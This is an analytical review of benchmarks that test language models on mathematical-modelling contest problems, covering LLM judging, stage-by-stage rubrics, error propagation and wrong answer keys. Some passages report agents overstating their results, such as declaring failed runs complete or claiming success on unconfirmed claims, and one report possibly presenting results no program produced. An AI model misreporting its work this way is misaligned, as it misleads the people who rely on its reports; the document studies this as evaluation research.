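*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines LLM judges with the contests' own marking schemes and human graders. It contains engineering problems at three levels. The first two have fixed answers, and the third has 43 open-ended tasks from the CUMCM, the MCM/ICM and an Asia-Pacific contest, dated 2010 to 2024. The researchers started from nearly 1,000 contest questions and kept only the few with an official scoring standard. They also left out problems that depend on complex diagrams or large tables.

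For each task, a language model drafted a rubric from the official standard, and two reviewers with engineering backgrounds checked it. Winners of national or international first prizes settled disagreements. The rubrics cover four abilities: picking out relevant information, reasoning with knowledge of the field, balancing competing objectives and handling uncertainty. Language models then scored the answers, and human graders reviewed and adjusted every score.

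Award-winning papers and solutions by top students averaged 8.74 out of 10, while the best of the 16 language models scored close to 7. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the leaders, and small models scored below 4. Specific criteria led to some harsh marks. On one task, Llama 4 got 0 for balancing objectives because it had not analysed any trade-offs, while GPT-4.1 got 7.5.

Zhou and colleagues tested models without scaffolds, so people's lead in their study does not contradict MM-Agent's win. GPT-4o without a scaffold also trailed the human papers on MM-Bench, by a similar margin (1.6 points).

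The three levels also allow a comparison between open-ended tasks and fixed-answer questions. Models that did well on one kind mostly did well on the other, so a model's fixed-answer score is a fairly good guide to its open-ended score. However, Llama 4 did worse on the open-ended tasks than expected from its other results, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did better.

Zhou and colleagues also rewrote each fixed-answer question as pure mathematics, so that the models didn't have to formulate the problem themselves. This raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 15.5% on the second level, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by only 2.5%. Formulating these short problems was an obstacle mainly for weak models. The researchers considered the same experiment impractical for the open-ended tasks, where it would have been more revealing.

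Language models are much better at marking fixed-answer problems than modelling reports, because comparing an answer with a stored one is much easier than judging a report. In a sample of 300 fixed-answer problems that people checked by hand, GPT-4.1 judged 98.67% of the answers correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.33%.

An official rubric does not guarantee comparable scores either. *Sci-Mind* used the same 43 tasks and, by its own account, the same procedure. It gives 28% for GPT-4o with a direct prompt, 51% for MM-Agent with GPT-4o and 63% for its own system. The two groups probably applied the rubrics with different strictness, because on a shared scale GPT-4o would fall below some of the small models in Zhou and colleagues' test and score less than half as much as its successor, GPT-4.1. If they did, neither set of scores is much use outside its own study.

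Having people review the machine's scores, as Zhou and colleagues did, should catch gross errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a similar process for the 2026 USAMO, where a panel of language models graded the proofs and the researchers then reviewed every solution by hand. But a reviewer who has already seen the machine's score may look for reasons to keep it, especially when no single line of a report can settle what score it deserves. Measuring how well the judge agrees with experts requires the experts to score at least a sample of the reports before they see the machine's scores.

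## How errors pass from one stage to the next

An overall score for a modelling report does not show where the work went wrong. One team may misread the problem but do everything else well, while another may understand the problem but write a program that crashes. Both reports could get the same mark, even though the first team's misreading wasted all the good work that followed it.

### Dependence and length

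The PMCM's radar problem shows how an early mistake can spoil later work. A radar measures a target's distance and its bearing, an angle usually measured clockwise from north. The textbook formulas for turning a distance and an angle into a position use an angle measured anticlockwise from east. A target 10 km away on a bearing of 30 degrees is 5 km east and 8.7 km north of the radar. A team that puts the bearing straight into the formulas swaps these two numbers and places the target more than 5 km from its true position. The team can do every later step correctly, from estimating the target's speed to predicting where it will land, and still get the landing place wrong.

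A stage depends on an earlier one if an error in the earlier stage changes the chance of getting the later one right. A task can be long, meaning it has many steps, without its stages depending on each other. In an exam with 100 unrelated questions, a mistake in question 3 loses one mark but doesn't make question 4 harder.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses the term "history error accumulation" for failures in which later steps reuse an early mistake as if it were correct. The output can then be internally consistent but wrong. For example, the swapped radar coordinates produce a mirror image of the true track, with the right speeds and smooth curves.

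A language model that sees mistakes in its own earlier work can also become more likely to make new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises experiments by Sinha and colleagues in which models looked up numbers and kept a running sum. Errors in the record of earlier steps caused further errors, and larger models were no less prone to this than smaller ones. The effect disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering.

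### Multiplying the stages

The usual calculation for a task with several stages assumes that they are independent and that the solver has to get all of them right. If a solver gets each of seven stages right 90% of the time, the chance of a faultless run is

0.9⁷ = 0.48.

At 95% per stage, it is 0.95⁷ = 0.70. Five more points at each stage therefore add 22 points to the whole.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes from the same arithmetic that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. A solver that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing six or seven steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. The paper also reports that real models depart from the assumptions behind this arithmetic, because their accuracy changes during a task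 and they sometimes correct their mistakes.

The multiplication still holds when stages depend on each other, provided 90% means the success rate at each stage when everything before it was right. The chance of a faultless run is still 48%, but dependence changes how many errors the other 52% of runs contain. If the stages are independent, about seven in ten of the faulty runs contain a single error, whereas with strong dependence an early error makes most of the later stages fail too.

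Published stage scores are usually averages over all runs, including those that failed at an earlier stage. If a task has seven stages and the average score at each is 90%, the share of faultless runs could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. It is 90% if all the failures fall in the same runs, and 30% if no run contains more than one failure.

In *FrontierChallenge* (2026), the systems' average scores on 97 multi-stage scientific tasks ranged from 67.5 to 87.9, but they fully passed only 3.1% to 20.6% of the tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding, in which each step adds its own separate chance of failure, as a useful baseline, not an established law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs either go well or fail badly.

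### Checking and revision

The calculation also assumes that the solver never corrects its errors. Suppose instead that it checks its work after every stage, and when it catches an error, which it does only some of the time, it redoes that stage once, again with a 90% chance of success.

| Share of errors caught | Success at each stage | Faultless runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 48% |
| Half | 94.5% | 67% |
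| Four fifths | 97.2% | 82% |
| All | 99% | 93% |

The timing of the check matters too. If the solver checks only the final result, always notices when that result is wrong, and then repeats all seven stages once, the figure rises to just 73%.

A check also has to be able to reveal the error. Checking that the radar track is smooth would not expose the swapped coordinates. But if a second radar stood 10 km east of the first, the faulty conversion would give two positions 14 km apart for the target described above, and the team would know at once that something was wrong.

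Language models do not reliably make such corrections unprompted. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps in two tests of using software tools over many turns. It corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any. If a solver repaired 18.7% of its errors in the seven-stage example, the share of faultless runs would rise only from 48% to 55%. Stronger models probably do better.

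Another way to keep errors from accumulating is to make each step so small that a model almost never fails at it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this approach and reports finishing without a mistake, so length alone need not cause failure. A solver with 99.9% accuracy per step that never corrected itself would have practically no chance of doing the same. But the method needs steps with right answers, and nobody can split the question of what a hectare of forest is worth into pieces that a program could check.

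### The PMCM study

An April 2026 study of PMCM problems provides the most detailed stage-by-stage evidence on a modelling contest and is also the source of the seven stages. The researchers collected 97 problems, used a language model to convert the PDFs into text, and had people correct the formulas.

Each problem is divided into subtasks. The radar problem has four: converting the raw measurements, estimating each target's motion, working out which measurement belongs to which target, and predicting where the targets will go. Each subtask is scored at all seven stages, so a report on the radar problem receives 28 scores, whereas MM-Bench's general rubric would give it four.

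A language model drafted three to five criteria for each stage of each subtask, with points adding up to 100 and a description of what would earn a high, middling or low score. Experts then verified the criteria. For the first radar subtask, one criterion at the formulation stage is whether the solution explains how it converts the problem's angles into those used by standard mathematical functions, which would catch the swapped coordinates. At the code stage, one criterion is whether the program produces an ordered list of positions with their uncertainties, times and radars. At the last stage, one is whether the solution discusses how the choices made in this subtask affect the tracking that follows.

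The judge was also a language model, instructed to rely only on the report's text, cite evidence for every score and treat anything the report did not state as missing.

The researchers tested Qwen models ranging in size from 7 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without extended reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini.

Three experts independently scored reports to check the judge. All were mathematics students with medals from modelling contests, two of them doctoral candidates and one a master's student. The judge's scores agreed with theirs at an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.673, compared with 0.012 for the general rubric.

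### Good plans and missing results

All the models scored best at identifying and formulating the problem, and their scores fell over the later stages. From model solving onwards, they often averaged around 5 out of 10 or lower. The researchers call this a comprehension–execution gap.

Larger models did not close it. Between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, scores for identification and formulation rose, though by less with each increase in size. Scores for solving, code and result analysis stayed low and roughly flat. (The 235-billion-parameter model belongs to a later generation, so its results mix the effect of size with other improvements.)

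To find the causes, the researchers took every subtask that scored below 8 at a given stage and had a language model group the judge's complaints. The table gives the two most common complaints at each stage, with the range across the four models analysed. A subtask can receive several complaints.

| Stage | Leading complaints |
|---|---|
| Assumption development | Assumptions not checked (67–74%); conditions for them missing (56–65%) |
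| Model construction | Incomplete model (46–81%); unclear variables or symbols (32–61%) |
| Model solving | No checkable solution (36–59%); key steps missing (26–45%) |
| Code implementation | Results not reproducible (72–76%); no usable code (58–89%) |
| Result analysis | No validation or comparison (54–62%); no meaningful results (44–80%) |

The models rarely proposed outright bad ideas. The judge cited unrealistic assumptions in at most 1.3% of the low-scoring cases and an unsuitable solution method in at most 2.6%. The models mostly proposed sensible approaches but did not carry them out or test them. These figures come from the study's tables, which its commentary sometimes contradicts. For example, according to the commentary, missing derivations account for more than half of the low scores in model construction for every model, but the table gives 9% to 21%.

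One report on the radar problem shows how much a general rubric can overlook. It named suitable advanced methods, stated its assumptions and gave detailed formulas. The general rubric gave it 9 for practicality and 8.5 under each of the other three headings. But the code did not run and produced no valid output. The stage scores were very different:

| Stage | Converting measurements | Estimating motion | Matching to targets | Predicting paths |
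|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 10 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Problem formulation | 9 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| Assumption development | 8.5 | 8.1 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Model construction | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Model solving | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Code implementation | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Result analysis | 1.5 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The general rubric gave 8.5 out of 10 to a tracking system that tracked nothing, which is strong evidence against the rubric but weaker evidence that errors pass from stage to stage. The third and fourth subtasks need the positions and speeds that the first two were supposed to produce. If the scores reflected errors carried over from earlier subtasks, they should be lowest on the last two, but code and result analysis both scored higher there than on the first two. The judge seems to have marked each part mostly in isolation.

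Another report, on swelling after a brain haemorrhage, scored 0.5 for code on one subtask but 10 for solving the model and 8 for analysing the results. Either the system ran a program and left it out of the report, which would be a fault in the write-up, or it analysed numbers that no program had produced, which would be fabrication. Readers can't tell from the scores which happened.

A third report, on predicting the properties of molecules, lost marks for a different reason. The task prescribed rules for filtering the data and a sequence of statistical methods, and the system substituted methods of its own. Its scores for model construction fell as low as 0.5. The researchers accept that each substitute was reasonable in itself, but object that the report never showed it to be equivalent to the required method. The objection is fair if the contest problem itself prescribes the method. If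 someone added that requirement when dividing the problem into subtasks, the criteria make an open-ended problem much narrower and penalise a defensible choice as an error.

### Weak points in the evidence

The agreement of 0.673 is respectable, but the experts and the language model judge scored against the same criteria. Two readers will agree more often on whether a report explains its angle convention than on whether its modelling is rigorous, which is a good reason to write specific criteria. The agreement shows that a language model can apply a checklist much as a contest medallist does, but both will miss anything important that the checklist leaves out. A harder test would be to have experienced contest judges rank the reports without any criteria and see whether the stage scores predict their ranking.

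The general rubric's ICC of 0.012 probably makes it look worse than it is. In the three cases the researchers describe in detail, every report scored at least 8.5 under every heading with this rubric. Scores that barely vary push the ICC towards zero, and a lenient grader lowers it further. The general rubric may still rank reports roughly sensibly, as GPT-4o did when Liu and colleagues compared its rankings with those of human graders. But it is clearly no use for deciding whether a report is good enough.

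The scaffold may explain part of the execution gap. It set the subtasks in advance, so a model that discovered late that the division was wrong had little room to change it. The researchers say the models treated their intermediate results as fixed, but a scaffold that passes each result forward would produce the same behaviour even in a model that could revise them. The flat scores for larger models also fit this explanation, because extra parameters do little for a model that can't run its program or return to an earlier stage. Qian and colleagues, by contrast, let their agents run code.

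A low score for code doesn't prove there was no working program, because the judge treated anything not in the report as missing. Many good human papers might do badly under this rule, particularly in the MCM/ICM, where teams can't submit their programs separately.

The lack of human papers in the stage results is therefore a serious omission. The researchers describe a gap between language models and human experts, but they compare only early stages with late stages, and models with each other. If award-winning PMCM papers also scored 9 for identifying the problem and 4 for code, the fall would reflect the criteria more than the models' abilities.

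The size of the drop is also uncertain. The study's introduction gives typical scores of 2 to 3 out of 10 for code and result analysis, but its results section puts the late stages at around 5 or below. These figures may describe different models or averages. The discrepancy matters because a drop from 8 to 5 means the system did patchy work, while a drop from 8 to 2 means it hardly did the work at all.

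The claim that errors propagate is an inference from the pattern of complaints. If errors propagate, we would expect vague assumptions early on and unverified results later, but we would expect the same from a model that is careless at every stage. Telling the two explanations apart requires replacing the early work with correct work and checking whether the later stages improve.

### What happens when the earlier stages are right

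Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchFlow-Eval*, did this for research projects, with much newer models. Their main task, which comes from a published paper on decoding movement from brain recordings, also has seven stages: reviewing the literature, stating the claims to test, designing a method, planning experiments, carrying them out, analysing the results and writing a paper.

In some runs, the system went through all seven stages and built on its own earlier work. In others, it started each stage in a fresh workspace with the published paper's version of the earlier stages. The table compares scores out of 100, averaged over two runs and two LLM judges. The planning score combines the scores for the first four stages using the researchers' own weights, and the execution score is for the fifth.

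| | Planning, own inputs | Execution, own inputs | Planning, correct inputs | Execution, correct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 41 | 77 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69 | 53 | 73 | 84 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 58 | 73 | 77 |

All three systems scored lower for execution than for planning when they worked from inputs they had produced themselves. With correct inputs, their execution scores rose by 19 to 31 points, and Opus 4.8 and K3 then scored higher for execution than for planning. Those two systems' low execution scores had therefore come largely from errors in earlier stages. GPT-5.5 still scored about 17 points lower for execution than for planning, so it was also weak at execution itself.

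The comparison does not completely isolate the dependence between stages, because starting afresh at each stage also turns one long job into seven short ones. GPT-5.5 stopped its first full run after 18 minutes, although it had 72 hours. It spent about 73 minutes in total on the separate stages, so some of its gain may come from the extra work. Extra work can't explain all the gains, because Opus 4.8 gained the most in execution and spent less time on the separate stages. A second problem is that the rubric came from the same paper as the correct inputs, so a system with a sound but different plan could lose marks in the full run and recover them once it received the paper's plan. Planting a single known error, such as the swapped radar coordinates, and leaving everything else unchanged would avoid both problems.

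GPT-6 Astra did only the full runs and scored 78 for planning and 66 for execution. Both were the highest scores of the nine systems, but the two judges disagreed greatly about it. For execution in its second run, Claude Opus 5 gave it 99, while GPT-6 Astra, the other judge, gave itself 54. Opus 5 awarded full marks for completing all ten required claims, although the rubric reserves full marks for claims that meet their criteria and Opus 5 had ruled that only three did. Both judges still scored the systems lower for execution than for planning on average, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

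The systems were told to revise and rerun any experiment that missed its criterion, which should have kept errors from compounding as calculated, but rarely did. In six successive attempts at the main claim on one subject's data, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its accuracy measure from 0.49 to 0.54 but never met the criterion. Part of the problem was that the systems misjudged their own success, which left them no reason to revise. In the first run, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported success on eight claims, of which Opus 5 confirmed three and four respectively. *FrontierChallenge* reports the same problem. With one widely used scaffold, 75.5% of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the job complete.

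### When the formulation is the weak stage

*Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which is closer to contest modelling, found the opposite pattern. It gave five models optimisation problems written in the language of business managers. Its scaffold wrote code, ran it, evaluated the solution and tried again until time ran out. The models did relatively well at making their code match their mathematical model and at reporting numbers that the code could reproduce, but worse at getting the mathematical model right. Even the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only about 1.65 out of 5 for the correctness of its mathematical model.

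In one of the problems, a workshop cuts rolls of material to fill orders that arrive during the day with deadlines of 50 or 70 minutes. The workshop holds only three rolls, and moving a roll takes half an hour, so the main task is to decide which rolls to keep close by and which orders to hold back and process together. An agent that treats this as the textbook problem of minimising wasted material can cut every roll efficiently and still move rolls two or three times as often as necessary. Its code may implement its model correctly, and its report may describe the code accurately, but both will repeat the model's original mistake.

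Both this study and the PMCM study tested DeepSeek-V3.2. In the PMCM study it appeared strong in the early stages and weak in coding, while here its code was more reliable than its formulation. The two studies define the stages differently, and Fu and colleagues deliberately built traps into their problems, which must have lowered the formulation scores. Their rubric can also be too narrow. In a problem about dividing 12 engineers between two teams, an agent that finds the best division by trying every possibility can get at most 2 out of 5 for its model, because the rubric calls for a specific advanced technique. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat the execution gap as a fixed property of a language model. A scaffold that runs and revises code can remove much of the visible failure, and the remaining errors may come from choosing the wrong problem to solve.

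Visible failures can also mislead people about where the trouble began. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classified failures from research papers and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. It assigned 65.7% of them to iterative execution and refinement, a stage that comes after the agent has interpreted the task and made a plan. Among the failures from research papers alone, the share was only 30.7%. Programmers report crashes and endless loops because they notice them, but they may never report a program that runs smoothly and answers the wrong question.

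Current agents no longer struggle to produce results for contest problems. In Wu and colleagues' tests from November 2026, all seven systems returned a file that the software could score on all 18 problems. Such a file can still be full of wrong numbers, but systems with no usable code or results, the most common failing of o4-mini in the PMCM study, could hardly have returned one so consistently. Wu and colleagues advise developers to train models on assumptions, formulation and sensitivity analysis rather than on solving equations. Assumptions and formulation belong to the early stages, at which the older models had seemed strongest.

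## Checking a model's numbers against award-winning papers

A judge who reads only the report can give high marks to a system that computed nothing. Wu and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark, TB-MathModel, by ignoring the report. Each system puts its results in a file, and a program compares some of the numbers with those in award-winning papers.

### One file of numbers

The benchmark has 18 problems, made up of problems A, B and C from the CUMCM and the MCM for each year from 2023 to 2025. An agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment on a computer, with the original problem statement, the official data files and standard Python software. It has four hours and no internet access. Student teams can use any website, but an agent with that freedom could look up the published solutions. Even without internet access, a model could still remember a solution from its training data.

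A template lists the quantities that the file should contain. For each problem, the program scores two to six of these quantities, all from the final question, for a total of 60 across all problems. The agent isn't told which ones are scored.

The template itself can be a hint. In the dragon-dance problem, one of the two scored quantities is "max_speed_ratio", the highest speed of any part of the dragon divided by the speed of its head. Anyone who reads that name learns the main idea of the solution, which a contest team has to find for itself.

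### The panel average

Wu and colleagues collected 99 Outstanding papers for the reference answers, using "Outstanding" for the CUMCM as well as the MCM. Five had no usable number, for example because the result appeared only in a graph. Each problem has between 1 and 18 papers, with a median of 4.

A system's score on a problem is its average agreement with the papers:

score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

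Here n is the number of papers with usable numbers. Each R measures how closely the system's numbers match those of one paper, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), counting only the quantities that paper reports. If a problem has three papers and the system's R values are 1, 0.5 and 0, its score is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 50%. Papers are weighted equally, so a paper that reports one of the scored quantities counts as much as a paper that reports six.

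For some quantities, such as profit, a system shouldn't lose marks for doing better than the award-winning team. Wu and colleagues therefore assign each quantity one of four criteria: higher is better, lower is better, close to a target, or exactly equal. Where higher or lower is better, a system that matches or beats the reference gets full marks.

This rule makes sense as long as everyone is solving the same problem. But a higher profit can also come from looser assumptions or a mistake, so the benchmark needs a way to check whether an answer is possible.

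### Answers that score zero

A second program checks for impossible values, such as a probability above 1 or a peak below the average. It also checks whether answers meet some of the constraints in the problem statements. In a 2023 CUMCM problem about a solar power plant, for example, the field of mirrors must have a rated power of at least 60 megawatts, and the mirrors must stand between 2 and 6 metres high. An answer that fails a check gets zero for the whole problem, however close its other numbers are. Wu and colleagues gave seven answers zero, four of them on the solar problem.

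The proof checker Lean also verified 624 small statements about the numbers, such as that a reported rate lies between 0 and 1. These proofs make arithmetic errors in the checks very unlikely, but they don't show whether the reported rate is correct.

The checks can only test what is in the file. A system that reports 59 megawatts gets zero. If a faulty simulation leads it to report 61, it passes, because the file doesn't give the position of every mirror. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest training models to supply the missing evidence.

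### The scores

The table gives each system's average over three runs, the standard deviation between runs and the cost of one run through all 18 problems.

| System | Score | Standard deviation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.58% | 2.93 | $246.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.11% | 1.33 | $272.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.81% | 1.25 | $2.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.75% | 1.55 | $99.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.23% | 1.12 | $23.26 |
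| GLM-5.3 | 57.78% | 1.30 | $28.15 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 52.66% | 1.17 | $8.30 |

Astra leads Fable 5.1 by about half the standard deviation of Astra's runs, and Wu and colleagues don't claim the difference is real. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 4.8 points lower than Astra and costs about a hundredth as much.

Even Astra's 4.8-point lead over Flash is uncertain. Astra scored higher on eight problems, lower on five, and the same on five. The differences vary so much from problem to problem that the lead has a standard error of about 4 points, so Flash could plausibly come out ahead on a different set of 18 problems.

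Wu and colleagues marked the tennis problem for exclusion but left it in these averages. Without it, the averages are 66.2% for Astra, 64.7% for Fable 5.1, 62.8% for Flash and 62.7% for GPT-5.5, and Astra's lead over Flash falls to 3.5 points.

More computation didn't always improve scores. When Wu and colleagues set Flash to reason for as long as it could, its cost rose and its score fell to 48.11%.

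They also ran Flash in four different scaffolds, got averages between 59.81% and 59.88%, and concluded that the benchmark measures the model far more than the scaffold. But these averages are suspiciously close. Single runs varied by about 1.2 points, so four averages of three runs each should spread over more than a point by chance, even if the scaffold made no difference. A spread as small as 0.07 points would happen less than one time in a thousand. Until someone explains it, the result is weak evidence that scaffolds don't matter. All four scaffolds were also general-purpose coding tools, so the comparison doesn't test scaffolds built for modelling.

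### Harder problems or less settled references

Astra's average was 36.7 points lower on the MCM problems than on the CUMCM problems. The MCM problems may be harder, or their references may be less settled.

The scores for individual problems, which Wu and colleagues give for four of the systems, help to compare these explanations.

| | CUMCM | MCM | MCM without tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 46.2% | 47.5% |
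| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.8% | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.7% | 39.8% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.0% | 42.6% | 46.7% |

Astra leads Flash by a modest 6 points on the CUMCM problems. On the MCM problems, excluding tennis, Flash is within a point of Astra and ahead of the other two systems. If the MCM problems were simply harder, the stronger systems should have a larger lead on them. The MCM scores seem instead to depend on which papers are in the panel. The results also contradict Wu and colleagues' view that the benchmark separates systems mainly through the MCM problems.

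The last column covers only eight problems, so this is suggestive at best. Perhaps expensive models are no better than cheap ones at choosing a good formulation, in which case the MCM problems could be harder for all of them equally.

Some of the low scores, though, come from differences in scale or grid size rather than a lack of skill. Several papers on a problem about lampreys give an index of the fish that lampreys feed on as around 1,080, on a scale the teams made up, while the language models report the index on a scale from 0 to 1. Another reference divides a region into a 6-by-6 grid, while the models use hundreds of cells. When Wu and colleagues stopped scoring some of the quantities that could not be compared, every system's score rose by 0.05 to 2.62 points.

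The contest a problem comes from is also only a rough guide to how settled its answer is. All four systems scored 100% on an MCM problem about searching for a lost submersible. On a CUMCM problem about prenatal testing, their scores ranged from 29.7% (GPT-5.5) to 77.0% (Fable 5.1), and the cheap Flash model scored 76.4%.

### How the human papers would score

A better way to decide between the two explanations would be to score each Outstanding paper against the others on the same problem, as if it were a system's answer. If the CUMCM papers averaged 90% against each other and the MCM papers averaged 50%, most of the gap would come from the references. Wu and colleagues don't report these scores, but they could compute them with little extra work for problems with two or more papers, because they already have the numbers from 94 papers and a program to score them.

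Without that figure, we can't tell how far 64.58% is from human level. Suppose a problem has four human papers, and each agrees 40% with each of the others. Each paper would then score 40% against the other three. A system that scored 46% would seem less than halfway to human performance, even though it agreed with the papers more than they agreed with each other. A score of 100% requires full agreement with every paper, so no team could achieve it if the papers disagree.

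Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the distance to 100% as the remaining gap to the human panel, and they base a second index on it. A system that matches Flash gets 1, and one that closes 8% of the gap gets 1.08. Fable 5.1 gets 1.081. But Flash also gets 1.081 when it runs in Claude Code, one of the four scaffolds, although its average score is only 0.02 points higher there. The index is not much use, because it doesn't separate Fable 5.1 from Flash in a different scaffold.

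Tennis is the only problem for which the human figure is easy to work out, because Wu and colleagues report how the 11 papers split. Each of the ten papers in the majority agrees with nine of the other ten, and the dissenting paper agrees with none, so the human average is 82%, against 36.4% for Astra. People would score far higher on this problem, but only because most of their papers reached the same verdict.

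### A wrong answer in a winning paper

The dragon-dance problem has a much more definite answer, and the paper that Wu and colleagues chose as its reference got it wrong.

The dragon's head moves at a constant speed while the benches follow it around a tight turn, and some of the handles people carry them by have to move faster than the head. At any moment, each handle's speed is a multiple of the head's, and that multiple doesn't depend on how fast the head moves. The team has to find the largest multiple that occurs during the dance. Dividing the limit of 2 metres per second by that multiple gives the highest safe speed for the head.

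The award-winning team calculated the ratio once per second, and the largest value it found was 1.4222. That gave a head speed of 2/1.4222, or 1.406 metres per second. But the ratio has a narrow peak of 1.6048 at 14.48 seconds, between two of the team's samples. At the team's head speed, the fastest handle would move at

1.4063 × 1.6048 = 2.257 metres per second,

which is well over the limit. The language models' answer of 1.246 respects it:

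1.2463 × 1.6048 = 2.000 metres per second.

Before Wu and colleagues corrected the reference, the twelve models that gave the right speed scored 49.82% on this problem, and the two that gave the wrong speed scored 100%. Those two may also have sampled once per second, or they may have memorized the published answer.

Wu and colleagues credit one of their feasibility checks with exposing the error. The check tests whether the reported head speed multiplied by the reported ratio equals 2. However, the paper's own numbers pass it, since 1.4063 × 1.4222 is also 2.000. The error affects both numbers, so someone has to calculate the peak ratio independently to find it.

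The correction also didn't give the models full marks. All four systems with published per-problem scores get 83.4% on this problem, presumably because other papers in the panel report different speeds. Some of those papers may contain the same kind of mistake, in which case the models are still losing marks for correct answers.

Other papers may have used a different turn. In *Research on State Modeling and Path Optimization of the Folk Activity*, Li, Wu and colleagues shortened the turning path to about 11.79 metres and found that the head must then go no faster than 0.967 metres per second. Their limit is lower because on their path some handle moves more than twice as fast as the head. The correct answer therefore depends on the path, and a team that optimised the path and made no mistakes could get a limit far from 1.246 metres per second.

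### Errors in fixed-answer keys

Stored answers on fixed-answer benchmarks can be wrong too, as the errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems showed. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a smaller scale in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a program could check. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several of them wrong, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers were right in all of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

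Chandra and colleagues also found, after the final runs, that two of their questions, though not open-ended, were ambiguous because they didn't fully specify which conventions to use. They accepted the alternatives that had come up.

The physicists could repeat a calculation and agree on the result, and anybody can do the same with the dragon's speed. This is an advantage of questions with one answer, but it depends on someone seeing a reason to repeat the calculation. People tend to recheck an answer key when a strong system disagrees with it, so a mistake can go unnoticed if the system and the key both contain it.

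### When no better key exists

The reference for the crop-planting problem from the 2024 CUMCM was harder to correct. Teams had to plan seven years of planting for the highest profit, first assuming that any surplus goes to waste and then that it sells at half price. The Outstanding paper used as the reference lists constraints that no plan can satisfy together with the official data, and the team didn't disclose how it calculated its profit figure. Wu and colleagues therefore kept one of the paper's assumptions, a cap on demand for each plot, and calculated the best possible plan under it.

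| Seven-year profit, in millions of yuan | Surplus wasted | Surplus sold at half price |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 40.4 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.3 | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 41.6 | 70.4 |

When the surplus sells at half price, both systems' profits exceed the optimum, DeepSeek's by 20%. (Wu and colleagues write that the optimum lies between the two profits in this case, but their figures show this only when the surplus is wasted.) No plan can beat a true optimum on the same terms, so each system must have assumed something different about demand, which would be a defensible modelling choice, or broken a constraint, which would be a mistake. The profit alone can't show which happened. If higher profit counts as better, the program will give full marks in either case.

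The published scores don't clarify how the program grades answers. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 averaged 99.7% on this problem and DeepSeek's Flash averaged 63.8%, even though Flash's profits are higher in both columns of the table. Either Flash did much worse in its other runs, or the program scores profit by how close it is to a target, so answers with too much profit lose marks.

The Juneau problem has no single optimum to calculate. The plans differ widely in their daily limits on visitors, but much less in the number of visitors per year. The expected yearly total is 1.49 million in the reference paper, 1.45 million in GPT-5.5's plan, 1.43 million in DeepSeek's and 1.73 million in Fable 5.1's. GPT-5.5 and the human team planned for about the same amount of tourism but disagreed on how crowded the busiest days should be. How much that disagreement matters depends on whether residents are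 bothered more by the yearly total or by the crowds on the busiest days.

All four systems scored 42.9%, so the scores don't help in choosing between these plans. The systems also tied on three problems besides Juneau and the dragon dance, so more than a quarter of the benchmark doesn't distinguish them.

The sustainability scores for Juneau didn't match because the template gave no scale. Wu and colleagues accept that Fable 5.1's choice of scale wasn't an error and that the template should have stated the range. Yet they gave one Juneau answer a zero because its values for sustainability and residents' acceptance had invalid units, which seems harsh if the template didn't specify any units.

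### What the numbers leave out

The instructions call for modelling decisions, sensitivity results and conclusions as well as numbers, but the program doesn't mark most of this. Explaining why an assumption is reasonable doesn't affect the score. Nobody assesses whether Juneau's council could understand the plan or whether the system considered what would happen if fewer cruise ships came. Work on the earlier questions in a problem counts only if it affects the final numbers.

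Checking numbers against award-winning papers brings the benchmark close to the fixed-answer tests that contests were supposed to improve on. The agent still has to build a model, which is more than most fixed-answer questions require, but it gets as much credit for a lucky or remembered number as for one from careful work. The advantages are that scoring takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and a system can't make up for missing results with fluent prose.

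A program of this kind and contest judges fail in different ways. The judges who honoured the dragon-dance paper could read its whole argument, but they either missed the unsafe speed or forgave it. The program checks the speed, but it would give the same mark to an answer of 1.246 with no working as to a full derivation.

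## What a contest score shows about solving problems from start to finish

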